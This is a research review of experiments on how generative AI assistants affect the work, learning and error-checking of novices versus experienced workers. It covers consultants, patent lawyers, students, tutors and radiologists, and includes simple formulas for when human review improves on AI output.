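Because the consultants were assigned to groups at random, about 84% of those with GPT-4 would have chosen the right brand on their own. At least one in six of these people therefore got it wrong because they had the model, and more than one in four did in the group that also received guidance. The guidance may have led people to trust GPT-4 more, although the difference between the two AI groups could be chance (p = 0.08).

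The graders who rated coherence did not know which brand was right. They gave higher scores to recommendations written with GPT-4, including wrong ones. After adjustment for the consultants' backgrounds, wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored around 7, while right ones written without it scored about 6, so anyone who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would have been misled.

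Consultants with less time at the firm were about 12 percentage points less likely to be right. That figure combines people with and without AI, so it does not show that experience helped anyone resist GPT-4's mistake. The study also used only one case of this kind, and current models are far better than GPT-4 was. It is evidence of how people cope when a model is wrong, but not of how often models are wrong.

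### Recognizing a good article

People who have never done a job may still recognize good work. Researchers from Stanford and Harvard tested how much this helps at IG Group, a British financial technology firm. As Rand (2026) reports in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, the 78 participants were 12 web analysts who regularly wrote investing articles for the firm's website, 26 marketing specialists, and 40 technologists such as software developers. Each planned an article and then wrote it, and the researchers gave AI to some of them at random.

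AI brought everyone to about the same level at planning. In Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), the regular writers averaged 3.82 out of 5 without AI, the marketers 3.04 and the technologists 3.02. With AI, they averaged 4.12, 4.18 and 4.05, respectively.

When writing with AI, the marketers scored 3.92, nearly matching the regular writers' 3.96. Harvard Business Review reports that the technologists scored 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it, while Rand gives 3.42 as their score with AI. Either way, they were about half a point behind the other two groups. By Harvard Business Review's figures, AI didn't improve the technologists' articles. Participants did write much faster with AI, taking 22 minutes on average, compared with 87 minutes without it.

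The researchers interviewed participants to find out why. The marketers had not written such articles before, but they knew what a good one looked like and could improve the model's draft. Many technologists copied and pasted its text because they could not tell which parts to keep. Planning required less of this knowledge, since people only had to decide whether a topic was good enough. Planning also followed a template that the technologists found familiar, so it differed from writing in more than the need for judgment. The experiment included only 12 regular writers, so their averages are rough.

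To use the assistant well, the marketers needed only enough knowledge of the field to edit what it produced, not years of practice at writing articles. Their success matters for companies that want to move people between jobs.

### Skill with AI and knowledge of the subject

The experiments in Kenya and at IG Group suggest that people need to know the work to use advice about it. In Anand and Idan's *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, however, skill at using AI mattered more than grades. They define this skill as the ability to elicit, filter and check a model's output.

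The experiment involved 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates. They took a test of what they already knew, then spent three days learning how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. On the final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%. More students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, so the students who finished in the two groups may not have been quite comparable.

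Students with more prior knowledge did not clearly benefit more from ChatGPT than students with less. The advantage of being skilled at using AI was greatest among those who knew the least at the start. If that holds in other settings, novices could make up for a lack of expertise by learning to question and check the assistant well.

It is unclear what this study measured as skill with AI, because the paper lists it among the things students rated in themselves but elsewhere says the researchers inferred it from behavior. The study was also fairly small, so it may have missed an effect of prior knowledge. Students with very little prior knowledge seemed to gain no extra benefit from ChatGPT. Anand and Idan suggest that these students may not know what to ask or notice when an explanation is misleading. Skill with AI may therefore substitute for much subject knowledge, but only once a person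 has the basics.

The subject probably matters too. Many textbooks and websites explain how language models work, so ChatGPT's explanations were probably mostly right, and a student who doubted one could ask for it to be explained another way. But a Kenyan trader wondering whether to cut prices needs facts about their own shop, which they can't get by asking the assistant again.

Skill at eliciting answers may also matter less than skill at checking them. In Kenya, the 36% of owners who used ChatGPT at least once a week before the assistant arrived did not clearly benefit more from it than other owners. The consultants who received guidance on using GPT-4 produced better work on the shoe but were, if anything, more often wrong about the brand. Anand and Idan combine eliciting, filtering and checking in one measure, so their results can't show which of these helped. Because filtering and checking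 are close to judgment, their study may challenge the assumption that only experts have judgment more than it challenges the importance of judgment.

### Knowing when to defer

Someone who can't check a suggestion can still use it well if they know how their own accuracy compares with the assistant's. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) separated this self-knowledge from ability. They showed 732 people photographs of 160 faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Some participants also saw an AI's estimate for some of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than the average participant but less accurate than the best, and the participants knew this.

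Caplin and colleagues found that AI helped people of low ability most. Among people of equal ability, those with accurate beliefs about their own ability, whom the researchers call calibrated, benefited more. The researchers estimate that if everyone were calibrated, AI would reduce inequality in performance by nearly twice as much as it did. They calculated this from their data and did not test it by correcting people's beliefs.

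A simplified example shows why it matters that people know how accurate they are. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and two people are each right 60% of the time. One knows these rates, follows the AI and is right 75% of the time. The other believes they are right 90% of the time, ignores the AI and stays at 60%. A third person, who is right 85% of the time but lacks confidence, follows the AI and falls to 75%. Each person only has to decide whether to trust the AI or themselves overall, without spotting any of the AI's individual mistakes.

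This works when the tasks are alike and people know how accurate the AI is. The Kenyan owners had no accuracy figure for their assistant's advice. Having one might have left the consultants worse off, because a high average score on assignments like the shoe would have given them a reason to trust GPT-4 about the brand. When an assistant is good at some tasks and poor at others that look equally hard, workers need to know how far to trust it on each task.

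### When advice narrows a gap

These experiments suggest a condition for when advice brings weaker people closer to stronger ones. Let q be the share of suggestions that are good for the person receiving them. A good suggestion brings a gain G if the person follows it, and a bad one brings a loss L. If the person follows a share h of the good suggestions and a share f of the bad ones, the average benefit per suggestion is

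q × h × G − (1 − q) × f × L.

Weaker performers often have more to gain from good suggestions, but they may also follow more bad ones. Advice narrows the gap between them and stronger performers when their extra gain from good suggestions exceeds their extra loss from bad ones, and widens it when the loss is larger.

Suppose a weaker person gains 10 points from following a good suggestion and a stronger person gains 4, while either loses 10 from following a bad one. Both follow 80% of the good suggestions. The weaker person can't tell good suggestions from bad and follows 80% of the bad ones too, while the stronger person follows only 10% of them. If 95% of suggestions are good, the weaker person gains an average of 7.2 points per suggestion and the stronger person 3.0, so the gap between them narrows. If only 40% are good, the weaker person loses 1.6 and the stronger person gains 0.7, so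 the gap widens. With these invented numbers, the gap narrows when more than about 59% of suggestions are good.

This is close to the "judgement burden" that Dang and Nguyen describe, but it adds the size of the gains and losses, because a few serious mistakes can outweigh many small improvements. The gap can change even when the weaker person is no worse at spotting errors. At Alibaba, for example, the strongest and weakest agents were both only slightly selective.

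The consultants' work on the shoe fits the condition, since GPT-4's suggestions were mostly good and weaker consultants seem to have gained more. The brand case is harder to classify. Following a wrong answer from GPT-4 hurt only consultants who would otherwise have picked the right brand, so bad advice can narrow a gap by making stronger people do worse. The average results don't show whether this happened.

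The Kenyan results would make sense if the assistant gave both good and bad advice and the weaker owners were worse at telling them apart. But nobody rated each suggestion for each business, so q and f are unknown, and it is easy to choose values afterwards that match the results. A stronger test would be to give owners sets of suggestions in which the share of bad ones is known and varies, and check whether the gap changes direction as the condition predicts.

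The formula fits planning at IG Group because the technologists needed little knowledge to choose an acceptable topic. It fits writing less well because the marketers also improved the model's text, and the formula only covers accepting or rejecting it. A fuller formula would let the value of a suggestion depend on what the person can do with it.

Anand and Idan's results are consistent only if the people who can tell good advice from bad are not always those who know the most about the subject. A company that wants to predict who will gain from an assistant should test how well people tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, because job performance or years of experience may be a poor substitute for that test.

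The condition also suggests two ways to help weaker workers. A company can raise the share of good suggestions, for example by having someone check them first, or it can help workers judge the suggestions they receive. Anand and Idan tried a version of the second approach by giving some novices a list of essential topics and an order in which to study them. These students scored 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for novices who used ChatGPT without the list, and their scores were less spread out. The list seemed to help the students least skilled with AI the most, although the evidence for both effects is weak. Requiring other novices to spend an extra hour a day with ChatGPT made no difference.

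## What can workers do when the assistant is switched off?

Workers who do well with an assistant may have learned from it, or they may only be passing on its work. To find out which, researchers take the assistant away and test these workers alongside people who never had it. Most of these experiments last no more than a few hours, which leaves little time to learn. A recent trial with patent lawyers lasted three months and ended with a test in which they had to find the faults in a bad draft.

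### Three months of patent drafting

A patent application describes an invention and lists claims, the sentences that define what the patent protects. A single word in a claim can decide whether a competitor may copy the product, so junior lawyers practice for years under senior ones. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) examines how an AI drafting tool affects this learning. David Autor is an economist at MIT, and his six co-authors work for Google.

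According to Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed summary in Korean, the researchers invited 24 law firms that regularly handle Google's patents to join the trial, and 11 took part. These firms put forward 156 lawyers, of whom 133 completed the introductory steps. The researchers gave the tool to 90 of them, chosen at random, and left the other 43 without it, balancing the groups by firm and experience.

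The tool, an unreleased Google program called InFlow, could rewrite a selected passage, insert new text, comment on a draft as an editor or expert might, and look for inconsistencies. Lawyers in the AI group could use it in their everyday work throughout the three-month trial. The other lawyers kept their usual legal software and got InFlow only after the trial.

About 10 days and again about 90 days into the trial, the lawyers drafted part of a patent for an imaginary invention, working from an inventor's notes and drawings. Only the AI group could use the tool. Two attorneys from an outside firm graded each draft without knowing who had used AI. They scored it from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria, including technical accuracy and whether the patent would hold up in court.

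Drafts from the AI group scored 0.34 SD higher at 10 days and 0.38 higher at 90. Junior lawyers (those with less than seven years' experience) gained more than seniors, as novices had in most earlier studies. Most of the benefit was already there after 10 days, so it probably came more from the tool than from months of practice with it.

### Reviewing a flawed draft

At 90 days the lawyers also worked without AI to review a patent draft that the researchers had generated with AI. The draft contained many errors of substance and style. The lawyers corrected its title, background, summary and claims, and wrote five to ten comments on its strengths and weaknesses.

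Suppose a draft patent for a folding bicycle says that the hinge "must" lock with a steel pin. The sentence is clear and describes the inventor's prototype correctly, but a competitor who uses a plastic latch could argue that the patent doesn't cover their bicycle. Patent lawyers call words like "must" "patent profanity", and they look for them in each other's work.

The review tests judgment because nobody tells the lawyers where the errors are, and remembering a good phrase from the assistant won't reveal them. In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) points out that reviewers need to assess the substance, notice what is missing and understand what each revision would change. Some errors take less judgment than others, since a lawyer could find every "must" with a search. The graders used the same five criteria as before, so the scores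 don't separate errors that are easy to find from those that are hard.

Seniors who had worked with the tool scored 0.45 SD higher on the review than seniors who hadn't. Juniors who had worked with it did no better on average than other juniors, but their scores were more spread out. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports more strong scores and more low ones among these juniors.

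Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer." On this account, only lawyers who already had a mental model of the work could use the tool to improve their own skills. A senior lawyer can compare an unexpected suggestion with what they would have written and ask why the two differ, but a junior one may have nothing to compare it with.

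Another possibility is that the seniors became better at spotting the mistakes AI tends to make, but no better at reviewing a colleague's draft. They had spent three months working with AI-written text, and the draft they reviewed was also written by AI. A second review, of a flawed draft written by a person, would have helped to settle this.

### Seven juniors without the tool

The claim about juniors rests on very few people. Of the 133 lawyers, 91 completed the review, 62 from the AI group and 29 from the other. Both groups lost about a third of their members, so dropouts are less likely to have distorted the result. But only 24 of the 91 were juniors, and only 7 of those had worked without the tool.

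The group sizes give a rough idea of the uncertainty. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ is about

2 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The margin of error is 0.9 SD for the juniors, 17 with the tool and 7 without it, so they could have gained as much as the seniors or lost as much. For the seniors, 45 with the tool and 22 without it, the margin is about 0.5 SD, slightly more than their estimated gain of 0.45 SD. Autor and colleagues may have narrowed these margins by adjusting for differences between firms and lawyers, but such adjustments rarely make up for a group of only seven people.

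Calling AI a "skill-disequalizer" requires showing that seniors gained more than juniors. The trial found a difference of roughly 0.45 SD between the two groups' gains, but the margin of error for that difference is about 1 SD. A clear gain for seniors and no clear gain for juniors would not show that the two groups responded differently.

The wider spread among juniors is uncertain for the same reason. With only seven people, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from about two thirds of the observed one to more than twice the observed one. The seven juniors without the tool may have been alike by chance.

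The original plan, registered in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), was for up to 350 participants to review drafts in both rounds. In the completed trial, participants reviewed a draft only at the end, so there is no early score for measuring how much each lawyer improved.

Google ran the study, paid its direct costs and supplied the tool, and the participating firms do patent work for Google. The registered plan lists Google's goal of gaining users as one reason for putting twice as many lawyers in the AI group. Blind grading by an outside firm protects the scores from most of this influence, and the finding about juniors is unlikely to help Google promote the tool. But the two graders often disagreed (their scores correlated at only 0.47 to 0.59), which makes real differences harder to detect.

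Despite these weaknesses, the trial is unusual because it combined months of real use, a test without the assistant and blind grading by experts. Its result for seniors is the best direct evidence so far that working with an assistant can improve a person's own judgment. The evidence that juniors don't improve is much weaker, and shorter studies of less experienced people have found both gains and losses.

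### Support agents during outages

The customer-support agents in the best-known study kept their productivity gains during outages of their AI assistant, according to Brosch, Langer and colleagues in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*. This is valuable evidence because the outages tested the agents in their normal jobs, without giving them a chance to prepare.

The evidence from outages also shows that an assistant can teach people something they keep, though not necessarily judgment. Most chats during an outage are ordinary, and agents can answer them with lines they remember from the assistant. Only the unusual chats during outages could show whether judgment had spread too.

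### Questions straight after the task

In the experiment in Argentina, participants lost access to the assistant as soon as they had sent their replies about the business problem. They then had to imagine that their boss had not read the email and wanted to know the root cause. After responding in their own words, they answered two multiple-choice questions, one about reading the chart in the report and one about a fact from the task.

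Cruces and colleagues found that lower-education participants who had used AI, or at least had access to it, scored 0.171 SD higher on these questions than those who had not. The higher-education group's gain of 0.071 SD could easily be chance. Without AI, the gap between the education groups on the follow-up was 0.300 SD, so with AI it was

0.300 + 0.071 − 0.171 = 0.200 SD.

Even this modest narrowing could be chance (p = 0.398). On the assisted task, by contrast, about three quarters of the gap had closed.

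Earlier access to the assistant improved answers to the question about the root cause but made no difference to the multiple-choice answers. Many participants had just read the assistant's diagnosis, so they could answer the boss by remembering it. Nobody had to diagnose a new problem, so Cruces and colleagues write that the gains "carry over" and avoid calling them learning.

Brosch and colleagues focused more on understanding. They recruited 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve vocational schools in Germany and gave a random group ChatGPT Pro accounts. The rest worked without internet access, as they would in their official exams. After a shared warm-up task, each apprentice attempted one task from the curriculum and two more advanced tasks of the kind early-career software or network engineers do.

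AI roughly doubled the apprentices' scores, raising them by 26 to 44 percentage points depending on the task, and by 26 to 31 points on the tasks beyond their training. After each task, everyone answered four comprehension questions without AI. The apprentices who had used ChatGPT showed no loss of understanding, and on several tasks they understood the material better than those who had not.

Apprentices who used ChatGPT may have learned more partly because it kept them from giving up. On the hardest task in each specialty, they were much more likely to submit a real answer. Someone who leaves a task blank learns little from it, so an apprentice who only half follows ChatGPT's explanation could still learn more. The comparison group also had no websites or documentation to consult. The result therefore suggests that apprentices understand more after working with ChatGPT than after struggling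 alone, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT is better than a web search.

### Law students and the order of tasks

A trial at the University of Minnesota tested whether using AI at one stage of a legal problem helps at the next. Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz ran it with about 100 second- and third-year law students, according to the website Midwest Frontier AI. The students worked through a sequence of tasks, including drawing together legal materials, applying the rules to a case and revising an analysis.

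Students who used AI early on did better later, even after losing access to it, which surprised the researchers. Schwarcz discusses the results in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a podcast episode with Jen Leonard and Bridget McCormack that also covers the risks of using AI to revise legal work.

Applying legal rules takes more than recall, so this result is more encouraging than the Argentine one. But a good explanation of the rules at the first stage would make the next stage easier, so the students may have understood one area of law better without improving at legal reasoning in general. A test of general reasoning would use a dispute from an area they had not studied with AI.

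### Consultants doing data science

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether consultants at Boston Consulting Group gained knowledge they could apply to new questions, and found no sign that they did. They asked general consultants, most of whom had no coding experience, to do work the firm would normally give to a data scientist. Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute tasks in coding, statistics and prediction. The researchers had designed the tasks so that GPT-4 could not solve them alone.

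A randomly chosen group of consultants received ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training in using it. The others got training in using Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and similar public resources. Among the 487 consultants who submitted work, those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. ChatGPT users who already had some coding skills matched professional data scientists on coding and statistics.

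Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and the researchers found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better. They compare the tool to an exoskeleton, a frame that helps people move only while they wear it.

The consultants had only a few hours to learn a new field, and the comparison group spent those hours learning from other sources. So despite the result, the ChatGPT users may have learned something, perhaps about as much as people who looked things up on Stack Overflow. But the firm could not use their large advantage on the tasks to judge what they could do without ChatGPT.

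Wiles and colleagues also asked the consultants to predict which types of problem ChatGPT could solve. After the experiment, those who had used it made worse predictions than those who had not and were more overconfident about its abilities, perhaps because it had just helped them do work they could not have done themselves. This short, successful experience seems to have made them worse at knowing where the assistant is likely to fail, which is part of judging its suggestions.

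### Students and programmers who did worse

Two other experiments found that people can end up knowing less than they would have without AI. Brosch and colleagues contrast the first with their own results. In that experiment, Hamsa Bastani and co-authors (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practiced math problems and then took an exam on the same material without any help.

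During practice, one group used a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and gave the answer if a student asked. A second group used a version that gave hints instead. Its instructions included the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. A third group practiced with only their books and notes.

In practice, students with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the guided chatbot scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while students who had used the guided one scored about the same as that group. The guided chatbot's hints prevented the loss, but the higher practice scores didn't lead to visibly better exam results.

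In the second experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers, mostly juniors, complete coding tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. One likely reason is that programmers without AI ran into more errors of their own and had to fix them. Debugging is close to what the patent lawyers had to do with the flawed draft.

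Programmers who handed all the coding to the assistant saved some time but learned little about the library. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts, did much better on the quiz. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

### What each test measured

The table sorts the studies by how far the unaided test was from the work people had done with the assistant.

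| Who took part | What they did without AI | How they had used AI | Result compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine adults | Recalled the cause of a problem they had just worked on | As they liked, often to draft the whole reply | Better for the lower-education group, no clear change for the other |
| German apprentices | Answered questions about a task they had just done | As they liked | No worse, and better on several tasks |
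| Programmers | Took a quiz on a library they had just used | As they liked, with some handing over all the coding | Worse |
| Support agents | Did their usual job during an outage | For suggestions during live chats | Gains remained |
| Math students, unrestricted chatbot | Solved exam problems on topics they had practiced | To get answers on request | Worse |
| Math students, guided chatbot | Solved exam problems on topics they had practiced | To get hints | About the same |
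| Law students | Did a later task in a legal exercise | At an earlier stage | Better |
| Consultants | Answered new technical questions on related topics | To solve problems outside their field | No clear gain |
| Senior patent lawyers | Corrected someone else's flawed draft | In three months of daily work | Better |
| Junior patent lawyers | Corrected someone else's flawed draft | In three months of daily work | No average gain, but too few people to be sure |

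Without the assistant, workers did not consistently do better on tests of memory than on tests of reasoning. The apprentices and the programmers both answered questions about technical work they had just finished, but AI helped one group's understanding and harmed the other's. The senior lawyers improved on what was arguably the hardest test.

The way people used the assistant explains more. Both clear losses occurred where people could get a finished answer without working it out. The Argentine participants could do that too, and most pasted in the assistant's whole text, but they did no worse afterwards.

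The difference may lie in what people would have done without AI. The math students could have learned by working through the problems with their notes, but the chatbot let them skip that practice. Many apprentices would have left the hardest task blank, so ChatGPT replaced very little practice and gave them something to learn from. In Argentina, the lower-education group found the task harder without AI and was the only group with a clear gain afterwards. If so, an assistant would do the most harm to people who can learn a task by doing it but haven't yet done so. Junior patent lawyers are in that position, while seniors have already had years of practice.

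This explanation fits the results after the fact, but none of the experiments was designed to test it. Researchers could test it by giving people the same assistant for tasks at several levels of difficulty. If the explanation is right, people should lose most on tasks they could have managed alone with some effort, and gain on tasks they would otherwise have abandoned.

### The part that effort plays

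To look more closely at effort, Cruces and colleagues split the participants who had access to AI into four groups, based on whether they asked the assistant for help with more or fewer parts of the task than the median participant and whether they spent more or less time on the task. The figures below compare the other three groups with the one that asked for little help and spent little time.

| Help from the assistant | Time on the task | Score on the task | Score afterwards, without AI |
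|---|---|---|---|
| More | More | +1.878 SD | +0.732 SD |
| More | Less | +1.972 SD | +0.065 SD |
| Less | More | | Also high |

Among people who asked the assistant for a lot of help, those who worked quickly did as well on the task as those who worked slowly, so an employer who saw only their replies to the boss could not have told the two groups apart. Once the assistant was gone, those who had worked quickly did hardly better than people who had used it little and made little effort.

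People chose how much time to spend, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who spends more. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for education, age, gender, employment status and work experience, but they could not account for interest in the problem. Time is also a rough measure of effort, because some people read slowly and others leave the page open while they do something else.

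The math experiment gives firmer support because Bastani and co-authors randomly chose which students got the chatbot that withheld answers. But that chatbot also had the correct solutions, so it made fewer mistakes than the other one, which may explain some of its advantage.

The studies support the limited conclusion that people retain more from using an assistant if they work through the problem themselves, and that an assistant that gives finished answers makes it easy to skip that work. This could also explain why the junior lawyers' scores spread out, if the spread wasn't just chance. Some juniors may have examined the tool's suggestions and learned from them, while others accepted the text and missed the practice. Records of how each junior used InFlow could show whether those who questioned its suggestions scored higher on the review.

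In Argentina, people who spent a long time on the task and asked for little help also did well afterwards, when they worked alone. How well they did seems to have depended more on the thinking they had done than on how much of the answer the assistant had given them.

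## Can less experienced people oversee AI-assisted work?

Oversight means checking AI output or AI-assisted work and being able to correct or stop it. Companies often leave this to the assistant's users, many of whom are junior. Experiments in tutoring, data science, teaching and medicine have tested how well people with different amounts of experience do it.

### From a wrong suggestion to a correction

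Suppose a new team leader at the note-taking company approves replies before they go out. A customer has just spent a week offline, and the assistant has drafted the usual advice to reinstall the app. To save the customer's notes, the team leader has to suspect that something is wrong with a reply that is usually right. They then have to find the fault, which is the unstated assumption that the notes have already reached the company's servers. They also have to know that the customer should connect to wifi and wait instead. Finally, they have to hold the reply back, even if forty other customers are waiting.

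The chance that a reviewer corrects an error is the product of the chances of completing each step, given success at the ones before. A reviewer who succeeds 80% of the time at each of the four steps will correct about 41% of errors (0.8⁴). If the reviewer knows the right answer only 40% of the time and the other three steps stay at 80%, that falls to about 20%.

Inexperience can reduce any of these chances. A novice may not know what to expect and so miss a strange suggestion, may not know where such work usually goes wrong, may not know how to fix the error, or may not dare to overrule the software. But someone who only suspects an error can still pass the case to a person who knows more.

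### Novices who gained by trusting the AI

Too much suspicion is also harmful. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Good praise names what the student did and credits effort, so "good job" would fail. Everyone first took a short lesson on these rules.

Participants judged 20 replies without AI and 20 with each of four versions of AI help. One version gave only GPT-4's verdict, and the others added a written explanation, highlighted phrases or both. The researchers chose the replies so that GPT-4 judged 16 of every 20 correctly. The table averages the results for the four versions.

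| | Trained tutors | People recruited online |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Right with AI | 72% | 76% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 18% | 11% |

The online recruits trusted the AI more. They made more mistakes when it was wrong and fewer when it was right, and they scored higher overall because it was usually right. Both groups would have scored higher, at 80%, if they had accepted every AI verdict.

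The AI caused only some of the errors in the third row. Without the AI, both groups misjudged slightly more than half of such replies, so these were already hard cases. The AI's wrong verdicts raised the error rate by about 26 percentage points for the online recruits and 18 for the tutors.

Without AI, the tutors did no better than the recruits, and their average age was 22. So the study compares different levels of trust in the AI more than different levels of skill. It shows that people without special skill can do well by deferring to a model that is usually right, but a company that relied on them to catch the model's mistakes would miss most of them.

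### A model that predicted its own inputs

Errors are harder for a reviewer to find in a long piece of work than in a verdict on one sentence of praise, because there are more places to look. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, to do a hiring test for data scientists. The professionals had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave.

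The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to invent a stand-in. The agent tended to do this badly. For example, it might label everyone with long hours and few meetings as likely to leave, then train a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. The model would appear about 90% accurate, but it would only have learned the agent's own rule, so its results would provide no information about who leaves.

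Of the 15 participants who got as far as building a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of them noticed it. Seven were novices and four were experts, by their own ratings of their data-science skill. One designer kept reading the agent's output while admitting that they "cannot really pick out issues".

Participants who left more of the work to the agent finished more of it but understood less. Those who scored in the upper half of the scale for understanding completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the others. The higher scorers' work was also somewhat more valid, at 62% against 51%, but with so few participants, a difference that small could easily be chance. So the evidence that delegation reduces understanding is much stronger than the evidence that it makes the work less valid.

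Experience only helps reviewers who examine the work. Experts understood more than twice as much as novices on average, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the job to several agents and ran out of time before looking at the result.

The participants also reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed analysis without AI. Most caught errors that were visible in the text, such as a plan to exclude everyone who had not adopted the software under study. Nobody noticed that one passage interpreted a negative correlation when the number printed nearby was −0.005, which is practically zero. A reviewer can find that error only by comparing the claim with its evidence.

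Seven of the twelve novices were also less involved in supervising the agent than they had said they would be, and none were more involved. A company that asks junior staff whether they check the agent's work may therefore get an overly reassuring answer. However, these participants were describing their usual jobs, and the test was unfamiliar.

### Twenty-six planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how often reviewers noticed errors planted in an AI system's scores. Twelve graduates with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos alone, from 1 to 5 on ten criteria such as accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and a check confirmed that 26 of the changed scores were clearly wrong.

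The reviewers disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's sound scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four. They missed most of the planted errors even though they had been told that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores rather than copy them.

They seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% where the researchers had planted an error and 17% where the AI was sound. Because they had already committed to a score of their own, leaving it alone was often the right response to a bad suggestion. When they did revise a score beside a planted error, they moved toward the error only 17% of the time. In a job where the AI's answer takes effect unless someone objects, the same reluctance would let errors through.

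The 44% probably overstates how well such reviewers would do with errors that require specialist knowledge, because the researchers removed planted errors that nobody could verify from the video alone. A biology video contained an error they hadn't planted. It placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, when it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 reviewers accepted the explanation, but the AI system flagged it. One reviewer said they didn't know enough biology to judge. People who were experienced at teaching were novices at meiosis, so "experienced" has to mean experienced in the subject under review.

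### Wrong advice about breast scans

Radiology offers the clearest comparisons between more and less experienced people. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists on written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong in about half of the cases each trainee saw. Ten trainees were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast-imaging placement.

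The trainees had to classify each case and choose the next step, such as a biopsy or a routine screening a year later. Early trainees chose the right next step 77% of the time when the AI's risk estimate was correct and 45% when it was wrong. Advanced trainees' accuracy barely changed, at 91% and 89%. When the patient had cancer, early trainees chose correctly 92% of the time if the AI's estimate was right and 48% if it was too low.

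Some trainees recognized what the findings meant but still acted on the AI's wrong estimate. When shown a wrong estimate, trainees classified 93 cases correctly, but in 18 of those they chose the next step that the estimate implied.

The study had no cases without an AI estimate, so the early trainees' fall of 32 percentage points combines the help from right estimates with the harm from wrong ones. Each group also had only ten people, and the AI was wrong half the time, making it much worse than one a hospital would use.

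In an earlier experiment, experience protected people less. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

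The two studies' results probably differ because the errors were harder to see in Dratsch's. Dratsch's readers had to find the abnormality in a real image, whereas the Turkish trainees received a written description of it. The wrong risk estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points. So experience may protect people well when they are given the evidence, but much less when they have to find it themselves.

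*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which AI improved accuracy most for the most junior doctors. The paper warns that this group benefits most from correct alerts but can also be harmed most by incorrect ones.

### When deferring beats correcting

All of this assumes that a good reviewer improves the AI's output. If the AI is right more often than an expert reviewer, a novice who accepts all its suggestions may serve customers or patients better than an expert who overrides some of them.

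The condition is simple to derive. Let m be the share of the AI's answers that are right. Suppose the reviewer fixes a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share f of the right ones. After review, the share of right answers is

m × (1 − f) + (1 − m) × c,

which is higher than m only if m is below c / (c + f).

The teaching-video reviewers caught 44% of errors and objected to 10% of sound scores. If every objection to an error had corrected it, and every objection to a sound score had replaced it with a wrong one, review would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 81% of the time (0.44 / 0.54). In the praise experiment, the tutors overruled 30% of wrong verdicts and 18% of right ones, so their review would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 63% of the time. The online recruits' threshold was about 65%. The tutors caught more errors than the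 recruits but were no better as overseers, because they also rejected more good advice.

Medical models may now be well past such thresholds. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians working with reference materials.

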